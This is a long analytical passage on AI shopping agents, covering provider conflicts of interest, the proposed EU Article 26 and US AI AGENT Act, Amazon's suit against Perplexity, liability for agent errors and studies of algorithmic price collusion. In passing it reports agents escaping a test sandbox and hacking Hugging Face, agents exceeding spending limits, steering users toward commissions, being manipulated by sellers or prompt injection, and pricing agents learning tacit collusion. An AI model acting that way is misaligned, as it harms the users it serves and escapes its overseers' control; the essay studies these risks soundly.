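An agent trained to increase revenue could learn which products pay the provider best and do this without being programmed to. The CMA is especially worried about agents that companies optimise for sales or other commercial goals. If every seller paid the same 5%, the provider would have no reason to favour one seller over another at the same price. But it would still lose five cents for every dollar its agent saved by bargaining, and it would earn nothing if the agent advised the user to repair her old machine.

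Paid placement changes which products the agent considers before it ranks them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the marketplace controlled the sponsored slot, but a provider that sold places on its agent's shortlist would have similar power across every shop the agent visited. The provider could truthfully say that payment doesn't affect how its agent ranks products, if payment only affected which products made the shortlist.

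A provider that sells its own goods has more to gain from favouring them. If it buys a dishwasher for $500 and sells it for $600, it makes $100 before other costs, whereas a 5% commission on a rival's $600 dishwasher earns it $30. It can also leave rivals out of the search. The CMA warns that consumers may be unable to move an agent's memory of their preferences to another provider. A user who would have to teach a new agent about her household is less likely to switch, even if she suspects that the old one favours its provider.

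The user doesn't see the rejected products or the commissions, but a regulator could test for bias by giving the agent the same request many times and changing only the commission. If the agent chooses a product more often when its commission is higher, the agent is biased. The regulator would still need the provider's cooperation or its records.

The CMA thinks current UK law covers much of the problem. It says an agent that steers or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is "likely to be unlawful," and Ashurst's *Free agent?* confirms that the CMA's power to fine companies applies. The CMA also describes a hypothetical service that shops, switches energy suppliers and manages subscriptions for its user. It suggests that such an agent should disclose its incentives, affiliations and any limits on its search, and get confirmation before high-risk actions. These are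 illustrations of good practice, so a provider that ignored one would not automatically break the law. Two legislative proposals would turn similar ideas into specific duties.

### Three settings and a conflict rule in the EU proposal

Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to any business that supplies consumers with software that can make contracts for them. According to Legal 500, this software includes retailers' shopping assistants and independent agents. Dolejš reports that it could also include simpler tools that follow fixed rules, and that software meets the definition even if the user approves every purchase.

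When the consumer first uses the agent, she would have to choose one of three settings:

- She confirms every contract the agent proposes.
- She confirms only certain contracts, using criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
- She confirms nothing, and the agent makes contracts by itself.

The provider would have to send the consumer a record of her choice in a form she can keep, and she could change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show her the key information, including the price and the seller's identity.

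If a consumer asked to confirm any purchase above $600, the agent could buy a $580 dishwasher without asking her but would have to ask before paying $720. A provider whose agent paid $720 without asking would probably have broken Article 26.

A separate rule, Article 26(4)(b), applies if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has any conflict of interest involving the merchant. The agent must then disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she chose the setting with no confirmations. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while one funded by commissions or sponsored placements would need confirmation each time. Dolejš reports that Busch thinks the disclosure duty would keep AI agents from becoming "double agents" and calls the rules on agents the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch is not neutral,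 since the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work.

Legal 500 describes the conflict rule as a duty of loyalty, but the rule covers only part of that duty. In agency law, a human agent generally can't keep a commission from the other side unless the principal knows about it and agrees. Article 26 would apply much the same rule to software. But a human agent must also look for the best deal for the principal, and disclosure alone doesn't achieve that. The buying agent could propose machine B for $590, disclose the commission, and never mention machine A for $540. The consumer would know about the conflict but not that it is costing her $50. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the agent to also show the best offer that pays its provider nothing.

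The conflict rule may also miss some cases where a provider excludes a seller. Suppose a provider leaves out a shop because it competes with another part of the provider's business, then proposes a machine from an unrelated seller that pays the provider nothing. The provider may have no conflict involving the seller it proposed, even though a conflict determined which sellers it considered.

A retailer's own assistant raises a different problem. Legal 500 reports that the recitals mention a merchant's product preferences alongside sponsored suggestions. If every sale of the retailer's own stock counts as a conflict, its assistant could never use the setting without confirmations. If such sales don't count, the rule would miss the conflict with the most money at stake. One compromise would require confirmation only when the assistant claims to search the wider market, since a shopper who opens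 a shop's own assistant knows whose products it sells.

Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so its settings and conflict rule wouldn't apply to an agent choosing a loan or an insurance policy. Other EU laws regulate commissions in those markets, but the exclusion could still matter because people in Accenture's survey were most willing to accept full autonomy for recurring services such as insurance and utilities.

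The European Commission's explanatory memorandum also says the proposed Act covers fairness in contracts only to the extent that the practices involved count as commercial practices towards consumers. The Act therefore regulates how the provider designs and sells the agent, but leaves the question of whether the user is bound by the $720 purchase mostly to contract law.

As with Article 10, a breach would automatically be an unfair commercial practice. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that national authorities handling cross-border cases would need the power to impose fines of at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if they can't establish the turnover. The Commission could impose higher fines, but only for widespread infringements that affect much of the EU.

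### Loyalty and care in the US bill

On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in the US Senate. It would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to shop, manage accounts and handle other business for them on the online platforms it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine describes its duties as fiduciary-style, meaning that they resemble those of a trustee or lawyer, who must put the client's interests first. In effect, the agent's provider would have to:

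- avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm to the user
- follow her instructions and expectations
- use the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- protect her data, and not use it for advertising, behavioural profiling or unrelated commercial purposes
- keep auditable records in real time

These duties go well beyond disclosure. An agent that chose machine B because of the commission would probably be self-dealing. If it chose B without comparing prices, it might breach the duty of care, even though its provider earned nothing extra. Article 26 would do little about that mistake if the consumer had set the agent to buy without confirmation.

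The duty to follow the user's expectations is also broad. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs much more than she expected. A price limit would have prevented this, but people often leave out what seems obvious to them. A provider could meet the duty by having its agent ask about price when the user doesn't mention it. The bill doesn't specify who pays if the agent guesses wrong, or when an agent's purchase binds its user.

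Because the user can't waive these duties, a provider couldn't escape them by mentioning commissions in its terms of service, as many websites do now. It is less clear whether the provider could accept a commission that the user knowingly approved for one purchase. Article 26 would allow it, but under the US bill a regulator could argue that the commission is self-dealing even with the user's approval.

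Providers would have to register with the FTC before using the platforms' interfaces for agents, and certify that they comply with the duties. The FTC could remove a provider from the register, which would cut its agents off from those interfaces. It could also seek civil penalties, potentially for each affected user. A provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to comply unless someone proved otherwise. That would make certification valuable to providers, so consumers' protection would depend heavily on how strict the certifying bodies were.

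The duty to keep records could solve part of the inspection problem. An auditor can't test an agent's loyalty from a receipt for machine B, but could learn a lot from a log that also showed machine A, its price and both commissions. For this to work, the FTC or the standards bodies would have to make providers record the offers their agents rejected.

### How the proposals compare

The European Law Institute's model rules rely on design and disclosure. They are only advice to legislators, so no authority enforces them. The table compares them with the EU proposal and the US bill.

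| | Article 26 | AI AGENT Act | European Law Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The provider discloses a conflict and gets confirmation | The provider avoids self-dealing, and the user can't waive this duty | Mainly disclosure |
| Control | The user picks one of three settings and can change it | The agent follows the user's instructions and expectations | The user can confirm, object or opt out |
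| Enforcement | National authorities, and the Commission in the largest cases | The FTC, through registration and civil penalties | None until a legislature adopts the rules |
| Status in December 2026 | Proposed by the Commission | Before a Senate committee | Published in 2025 |

Article 26 is the most precise about control, and a regulator could check fairly easily whether an agent offers the three settings. The US bill gives much stronger protection against disloyalty, but its terms "self-dealing" and "expectations" are open to dispute, so a provider may not know in advance whether it complies. Combining fixed settings for control with a duty to search in the user's interest would probably work better than either alone.

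### The case against new duties

Opponents can point to the cost of complying. Dolejš reports that the Digital Fairness Act would apply to companies of every size that target EU consumers, with size affecting only the penalties. A start-up with a few thousand users would have to build the same settings and conflict notices as OpenAI. The settings are cheap to build, but the US bill's real-time records, certification and registration would be a heavier burden. Rules meant to keep agents loyal could then leave consumers with only a few large providers, several of which also sell goods or advertising.

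Consumers could also lose free services. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the US bill to strain businesses that depend on advertising and user profiling, and to push them toward subscriptions, flat fees or corporate sponsorship. Someone who buys one large appliance every few years has little reason to pay $10 a month for an agent. The CMA notes that searching and switching are hardest for households with little time or confidence, so the people who would gain most from an agent may be among the first to lose access.

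This objection is weaker if the free agent costs its users money in other ways. The user who bought machine B paid $50 for her free service, the price of five months of that subscription. She might still prefer this arrangement, but she can't decide without knowing about it. That is a good argument for Article 26, which would allow commissions if the provider discloses them, but a weaker one for a complete ban.

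Confirmation fatigue is a more practical problem. If a household's agent makes 20 purchases a month and earns a commission on each, Article 26 would produce 240 conflict notices a year. Most people would soon approve them without reading. Domínguez de Olazábal similarly thinks the proposal's rules on addictive features leave too much work to users. She recalls that companies made cookie consent tedious to navigate, and that the resulting frustration became an argument for weakening the law. The same could happen with shopping agents, since a provider that wants the conflict rule repealed has a reason to make its notices annoying.

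For now, the rule would interrupt few people, because only 9% in Accenture's survey would let an agent complete purchases alone. The rest would see the conflict notice on a screen they would look at anyway. If letting agents buy alone becomes common, lawmakers could reduce notices by exempting small purchases or uniform commissions. They could also require a notice only when the agent chooses an option that costs more than an equally suitable one that pays the provider nothing, though the provider would then be judging its own choice.

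FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson considers new laws on AI agents premature. The CMA similarly rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of AI in general for the UK because it could hold back innovation and growth. Agents that buy without approval are still rare, and a law written around today's products could soon be out of date. Existing law also offers some protection. If a provider advertised its agent as impartial while ranking products by commission, the FTC could already call that deceptive.

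That works less well against a provider that makes no promise of impartiality. Companies are also choosing now how to fund their agents, and a commission rule will meet more resistance if it comes after several large businesses depend on commissions. Waiting seems easier to justify for registration and certification, which need settled technical standards, than for a short rule against undisclosed payments. Ferguson's view also matters in practice because the AI AGENT Act would rely on the FTC to write many of the details and enforce them.

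### May a shop turn away the consumer's agent?

A loyal agent is of little use to a consumer if the shops she wants to use block it. If Amazon accepted only its own agent, for example, anyone who wanted an agent to shop there would have to use Amazon's, and Amazon profits from what that agent chooses. The CMA also warns that agents confined to one company's system may work well only within it.

Amazon tested part of this question in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' password-protected accounts at their direction. Amazon complained that the agent was disguised and argued that using it broke the store's terms.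 On 9 March 2026, the district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court found Amazon likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of whether the customers had.

Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon later called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Both had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Amazon earns money when people see its advertisements and Perplexity wants them to shop through it.

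The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the hacking law to AI agents, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes. Its conclusion that the user is the one accessing Amazon depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court reasoned that the assistant can't operate wholly independently because it relies on both the user's direction and those instructions.

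Amazon could argue the opposite from the same facts, since Perplexity's servers work out how to move around the store, while the user gives the goal and her computer makes the connection. It would be harder to describe the access as the user's own if the agent ran entirely on its provider's servers, kept her password and bought things while she slept. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented, so a different design could produce a different result.

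The court also found that the other conditions for an injunction favoured Perplexity. It thought an order would burden the company unnecessarily and restrict the development of new AI technology, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*.

Even a final win for Perplexity wouldn't give consumers a right to use their agents at Amazon. The ruling makes it harder for a shop to treat an invited agent as a hacker, but Amazon and other sellers can still block agents by technical means. They may also have other legal claims, such as breach of their terms of service.

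The AI AGENT Act would create a "right of delegation" on the platforms it covers, letting a user's registered agent use a platform on the same terms as the user. The platform would have to provide an interface on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and couldn't favour its own agent over an outside one. It could still impose security requirements and revoke access in appropriate cases, but it would have to report a refusal to the FTC, and the refusal would be subject to administrative review.

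Shops have legitimate reasons for caution. In July, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the incident when he introduced the bill. Those agents weren't shopping for anyone, but what they did helps explain why a platform would want to know which agents are connecting to it and be able to block one quickly.

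Under the bill, a provider would have to identify its agent and accept the duties of loyalty and care, and in return the platform would have to admit the agent. Identification would answer Amazon's complaint about a disguised agent. But the bill assumes that agents enter through a separate interface. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. Perplexity could either build an agent for the new interface or keep relying on the Ninth Circuit's reading of the hacking law.

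*Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* reports that Busch called in 2025 for the EU's Digital Fairness Act to require interfaces that agents can use. Article 26 wouldn't achieve this, because its duties fall on the company that supplies the agent, not on a shop that refuses to deal with the agent.

A right of access would also be hard to enforce. The US bill requires "functionally equivalent" access, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes over what that means. For example, a marketplace might show price cuts to its own agent immediately and to outside agents an hour later. Every agent could use the store, but the marketplace's agent would get the best dishwasher deals first.

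## When must the agent's provider pay for the loss?

If a consumer's bank refuses a refund and the shop holds her to the deal, she can still seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent. In the US, that company's terms of service will usually protect it. In the EU and UK they protect it much less, but she also needs a legal rule that allows compensation for purely financial loss.

### What users agree to

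OpenAI updated its terms on the day it launched ChatGPT Wallet. Section 14 of its *Service terms* makes users responsible for what "dots" (the company's AI agents) do for them, including "transactions made on your behalf." Users must give the agent suitable instructions and limits, review its actions, monitor their accounts, and promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider. Section 14 has no exception for an agent that ignores a limit.

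Outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also offer the services "as is" and cap the company's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, the cap would be $240. A free user who lost $120 could recover at most $100. She might not get even that, because the terms exclude indirect and consequential losses, and OpenAI could argue that money lost on a purchase from another company is such a loss.

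Users also agree to arbitration (a private process that replaces a court case) unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. They give up class actions, so thousands of people who each lost $120 to the same fault can't sue together. The terms let a user go to small claims court, which is probably her most realistic option.

Perplexity's terms are similar. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, quotes a September 2026 version that excludes liability "for damages of any kind" as far as the law allows. Google protects users more on price. Its checkout agent, available only in the US, won't complete a purchase if the final price is higher than the total the user confirmed. But Google tells users who receive the wrong item to contact the merchant.

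The merchant's terms may protect it too. Under terms quoted in Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, the US retailer Target treats purchases by a customer's Gemini shopping agent as "transactions authorized by you." According to TechSpot, Target told Business Insider that customers could still return these purchases under its usual policy. Without such a return policy, the provider could send a consumer to the bank or the shop, and each could answer that she authorised the purchase, without anyone having to consider whether the agent worked properly.

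### Which of these terms would a court enforce?

US courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which generally means one that is unreasonably one-sided and that the consumer had no real chance to negotiate. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms making users responsible for everything may be unconscionable. But consumers can't count on this protection. California law governs OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that companies can't limit damages for wilful harm but can generally limit them for an ordinary breach of contract.

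EU law gives consumers more help. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to her detriment. The Directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit her rights when the trader performs badly. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has nearly the same test.

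OpenAI accordingly offers Europeans a different contract. Its *Europe Terms of Use* commit the company to reasonable skill and care, make it liable for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up, and let her sue in her local courts. The $100 cap applies only to business use. Overspending by an agent is surely foreseeable, since OpenAI asks users to set limits.

However, the service terms are also part of the European contract, and they prevail if the two conflict. A court would therefore have to decide what it means for a user to be "responsible" for her agent's transactions. The clause is easy to defend if it means only that she, and not OpenAI, must pay the shop, but a court could well find it unfair if OpenAI used it to avoid paying for a fault in its own software. Terms for AI services in general have similar problems. Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative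 AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and found new concerns about responsibility, liability and rights.

Removing an unfair term doesn't entitle the consumer to any money by itself. She still needs a claim.

### A defective digital service

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives her one. It applies if she pays for the service or, in most cases, if she provides personal data in exchange, so it can cover a free agent. The service must match the contract and perform as consumers can reasonably expect from a service of its type. An agent that pays $720 after its provider promised to respect a $600 limit clearly fails to meet these requirements. It probably fails even without the promise, because the best recent models almost never exceed a price limit.

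Under the Directive, a provider that supplies the agent continuously, as with a subscription, must also generally prove that the agent was working properly at the time. If the agent falls short of the normal standard, the provider can rely on a warning only if it told the consumer specifically about that shortcoming and the consumer accepted it expressly and separately. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is not enough. Few consumers would expressly accept that an agent may exceed their spending limit.

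She can have the service fixed, pay less for it, or end the contract, but these remedies won't make up for the loss. A price reduction on a $20 subscription won't cover a $120 loss, and if the agent is free, there is no price to reduce. To recover the loss she needs damages, which the Directive leaves to national law. In Germany she can claim them unless the provider shows it wasn't at fault, but other countries have different rules. Busch thinks lawmakers need to clarify whether the rules on defective digital content protect consumers adequately in such cases.

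In the UK, a consumer can claim damages if a provider didn't perform a service with reasonable care and skill, or if digital content she paid for was of unsatisfactory quality. Courts haven't settled whether a buying agent counts as a service or as digital content.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the consumer must show that the provider owed her a duty of care, broke it by being careless, and so caused her loss. She doesn't need a contract with the company she sues, so she might be able to sue a separate developer if the fault lies in a model that her provider rents from it.

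The main obstacle to a negligence claim is that US and English courts rarely award damages for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. If there is a contract, US courts often hold the parties to it, so the $100 cap applies again.

Some exceptions cover people who take on a task knowing that someone is relying on them to do it carefully. In Canada, Jake Moffatt recovered part of his air fare under the related rule on negligent misrepresentation. A provider that advertises an agent to do people's shopping seems to fall within these exceptions, though it would cite its disclaimers as evidence that it never took on this responsibility.

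The consumer would also have to prove carelessness. In Liu's experiments, a simple software check stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, so a provider that left out such a check would look careless if its agent paid $720. Carelessness would be harder to prove if a seller tricked the agent into buying a noisy machine, since the available defences are slow and work only some of the time.

### Treating the agent like an employee

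An employer must compensate people whom its employees negligently harm in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Suppose a concierge company sent a human shopper who paid $720 despite the $600 limit. The company would be liable for the loss, and it seems odd that it could avoid liability by replacing the shopper with software.

However, an employer is normally liable only if a person has committed a wrong, and software isn't a person. It's also unclear who the employer would be. The consumer gives the instructions and the agent buys in her name, so treating the agent as an employee could make her liable to outsiders for its mistakes. In a dispute between her and the provider, the provider is better compared to the employer, because it chooses, updates and can withdraw the model.

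In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents and hold them to objective standards. Some rules make liability depend on what someone intended. Current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape liability under those rules by using AI. Under objective standards, a court could presume that a program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, ask whether it acted with reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. In each case, the people and companies behind the program would pay.

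Under this approach, a court would ask whether a reasonable shopper with a $600 limit would have paid $720. It wouldn't need to investigate what the programmers were thinking, as the majority did in *Quoine*. Choosing the standard is difficult when an agent's abilities differ from a person's. In the DECEPTICON tests, dark patterns worked on agents far more often than on people, so most of those agents were careless by human standards but normal for agents. The approach also doesn't settle how to divide the loss among the model's developer, the provider and the user, since all three are in some sense behind the agent.

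In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt explains why users are badly placed to control their agents. He draws on the economics of principals and agents, which studies how to get someone to act in your interest when they know more than you and can choose how to act. A buying agent creates the same problem because it sees offers the consumer never sees and chooses among them. Employers deal with this problem through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may not work well on AI agents, whose decisions can be hard to interpret and which operate at great speed and scale. For example, a bonus won't motivate a program, and a consumer who checks its every step may save little or no effort by using it.

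Agency theory is useful for diagnosing the problem, but its usual remedies are designed for human agents. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. These principles support putting pressure on the provider, which can retrain or redesign the agent, but they don't determine how much of a $120 loss the provider should pay.

### The new Product Liability Directive

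The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to avoid liability.

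But the Directive provides compensation only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, pure economic loss isn't enough. A consumer who paid $120 too much, or who bought a working but noisy dishwasher, has suffered none of the listed harms.

A consumer could have a claim if a prompt injection made her agent delete her family photos. She could also recover the resulting financial losses, such as the cost of restoring the files. For an ordinary bad purchase, she has to rely on contract or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

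### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Existing law often leaves the loss with the consumer. Whether it should is partly an economic question. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's purchases fail and each failure costs $100, so the expected loss is $2 per purchase. The provider can add checks that cost $0.40 per purchase and cut the failure rate to 0.5%. The expected loss then falls to $0.50, for a total cost of $0.90. The consumer could instead check each purchase herself, but that would take $3 worth of her time and save her at most $2.

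| Liability rule | What the provider does | Provider's cost | Consumer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consumer bears every loss | Adds no checks | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| The provider pays if it was careless | Adds the checks | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| The provider pays for every failure | Adds the checks | $0.90 | $0 | $0.90 |

The consumer doesn't check under any of these rules. When she bears every loss, the provider has no direct reason to spend $0.40 to save her $1.50. Competition could give the provider a reason if consumers knew each agent's failure rate, but they rarely do. In Anthropic's trial, people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they had got worse deals.

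A carelessness rule leads the provider to add the checks because omitting them would be negligent under a test that the US judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. The test requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and here the check costs $0.40 and prevents $1.50 of expected harm. In theory, this rule works as well as strict liability, which makes the provider pay for every failure. But the consumer would have to prove that a $0.40 check existed and that the provider didn't use it, which isn't worth doing to recover $100. Strict liability removes the need for that proof and gives the provider a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of.

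Strict liability gives the provider a financial reason to run the checks only if enough consumers claim. The checks cost $0.40 per purchase and prevent $1.50 in losses, so they save the provider money only if it expects to cover more than about 27% of losses. If only one consumer in five asks for a refund, the provider would pay an average of $0.40 per purchase without the checks and $0.50 with them, so it would leave them out. This makes class action waivers more harmful than they look and is a good argument for automatic refunds.

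The result also depends on the size of the purchase. Once the provider has added its checks, the consumer's own check is worth $3 of her time only if a failure would cost her more than $600 ($3 ÷ 0.5%). It makes sense to ask her to confirm the purchase of an expensive dishwasher, but not a tube of toothpaste.

### Objections to making the provider pay

If the provider covers every loss, the consumer has less reason to give clear instructions. She might ask for "a good dishwasher" without mentioning a price, then demand a refund when the agent spends $900. Someone who simply regrets a purchase could also claim that the agent misunderstood her. The usual answer is to reduce compensation when the consumer's own carelessness contributed to the loss. A signed $600 limit would make most of these cases easy to decide. If she hasn't given a limit, the agent can easily ask for one, so the provider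 should still bear some of the loss if the agent doesn't ask.

Providers would also pass on the cost. In the example, a fee of $0.90 replaces an expected loss of $2.00, so the average consumer gains $1.10. Constantin reports that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now, so it would have to find this money elsewhere, perhaps in subscription prices. A flat fee would be a bad deal for small purchases, since the checks prevent only $0.15 of losses on a $10 item. One faulty update could also spoil thousands of purchases on the same day, and a small provider without insurance might go bankrupt before refunding everyone.

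The strongest objection concerns cases where the seller manipulates the agent. A seller that lies about a dishwasher's noise could avoid the loss most cheaply by telling the truth, and would lose only the sales it had no right to make. The provider may be unable to protect its agent without serious drawbacks. Li and colleagues' defence, for example, worked well but made the agent much slower. If the provider had to bear the loss permanently, the seller could profit from lying.

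The consumer is poorly placed to pursue the seller over a conversation she never saw. The provider is better placed because it has the logs and may deal with the same seller thousands of times. It could refund her first and then recover the money from the seller. When the agent overspends, no seller has done anything wrong, so the provider should bear the loss.

### Getting the money back from the seller

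Some providers already have contracts that would let them do this. Under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (2026), merchants that send product data to OpenAI guarantee that it is complete, correct and current. They must also cover OpenAI's losses and legal costs if someone else makes a claim over that data. OpenAI caps its liability to a merchant at $1,000 but sets no cap on what a merchant may owe it.

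Suppose a merchant's data lists a dishwasher at 40 decibels, but it runs at 52. The consumer claims her $580 from OpenAI, which can then demand it from the merchant. Under their terms, OpenAI must notify the merchant promptly and let it control the defence and any settlement, so a provider that refunds customers automatically could lose its right to be repaid. The two companies would need to agree on a refund procedure in advance. The consumer can't enforce these terms herself, because they give no rights to third parties.

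The guarantee covers only the data the merchant submits. If a selling agent gave the false figure in conversation, OpenAI would have to rely on a different contract or the general law. Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum* makes the merchant the seller of record and, as between the two companies, frees Google from responsibility for any issues with an order. This helps Google if a merchant tries to pass a complaint on to it, but it doesn't decide what Google owes a consumer.

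A provider whose agent shops on ordinary websites may have no contract with the seller, but it could ask the consumer to transfer her claim against the seller in return for the refund. If the provider and the seller are both liable for the same loss, English law also lets the one that paid recover a fair share from the other. A single claim for $580 would rarely justify the legal fees, so a provider would do better to collect many claims against one seller. It could also threaten to stop buying from that seller, which may work faster than a lawsuit. OpenAI, for instance, can remove a merchant's products from ChatGPT at its sole discretion.

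When the fault lies in the model, the provider will try to recover the loss from the model's developer. The Digital Content Directive gives a provider a right of redress against a business earlier in the supply chain whose failure made the provider liable, although national law sets the details. In the US, recovery depends mostly on the provider's contract with the developer. OpenAI's service terms mention an indemnity for companies that build on its models, but the claims they describe concern intellectual property, not bad purchases. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover liability, logging and notice of incidents in their contracts with agent suppliers. A small provider that rents its model on standard terms may have little power to negotiate any of these, and could end up paying for mistakes it cannot correct.

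## Can agents push prices up by colluding?

Compensation from the provider for its agent's mistakes doesn't help a buyer whose agent did its job well but found every shop charging $560 for a dishwasher that would cost $480 under competition. Pricing programs can produce such prices without sellers agreeing to fix them. Researchers have seen this happen many times in simulations, and it probably happened at German petrol stations. Nobody has documented it in a real market where AI agents do the buying.

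### Why a program learns not to cut its price

Suppose two shops sell the same dishwasher at $560, and each makes a weekly profit of $140,000. If one shop cuts its price, it takes customers from the other and makes $170,000 that week. The other shop then cuts its price too, and both make only $100,000 a week for the next two weeks before prices recover. The first shop gained $30,000 and then lost $80,000, so it would have done better to leave its price alone. A program that tries different prices and tracks the results can learn this. Once both shops' programs have learned it, neither cuts its price, and the dishwasher stays at $560.

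Economists measure how far sellers have got with the profit-gain index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The monopoly profit is what each shop would make if one owner set both prices to earn as much as possible. If the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit is 150 and each shop makes 140, the index is (140 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100) = 0.8. An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the shops earn as much as a monopolist. The index measures sellers' gains, which don't always track buyers' losses. If sellers charge more than the monopoly price, the index falls because their profits fall, but buyers pay more.

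### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested Q-learning, an older AI method in which a program learns only from the results of its own actions. Two simulated sellers each chose among 15 prices. Each seller's program kept a score for every price it could charge after every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged last time, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each round, it updated one of them:

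new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ (0.95 in the main experiment) sets how much future profit counts. The last term accounts for retaliation. A price cut brings a high profit this round, but if the rival responds with low prices, the best score available next round is poor, so the score for cutting falls.

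The programs started by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Across 1,000 simulated markets, the index averaged 0.85.

High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In markets where both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78 (with costs of 1), the rival then cut its own price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. When the programs gave little weight to the future (δ = 0.35), so that retaliation hardly mattered to them, the index fell to 0.16. These results are good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

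### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect in real prices. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the researchers didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might adopt the software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison, so they used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

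In the working paper version of their study, Assad and the others found that the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Weaker competition explains the pattern better, although price data can't show how the programs weakened it.

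A margin is the difference between price and cost, so a 28% higher margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a dishwasher costs the shop $500 and sells for $600, a 28% higher margin would raise the price by $28, or just under 5%.

### Language models and the wording of their instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers in almost the same simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that their rival was software.

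The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability." The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Neither suggested colluding, and a shop owner could write either one in good faith.

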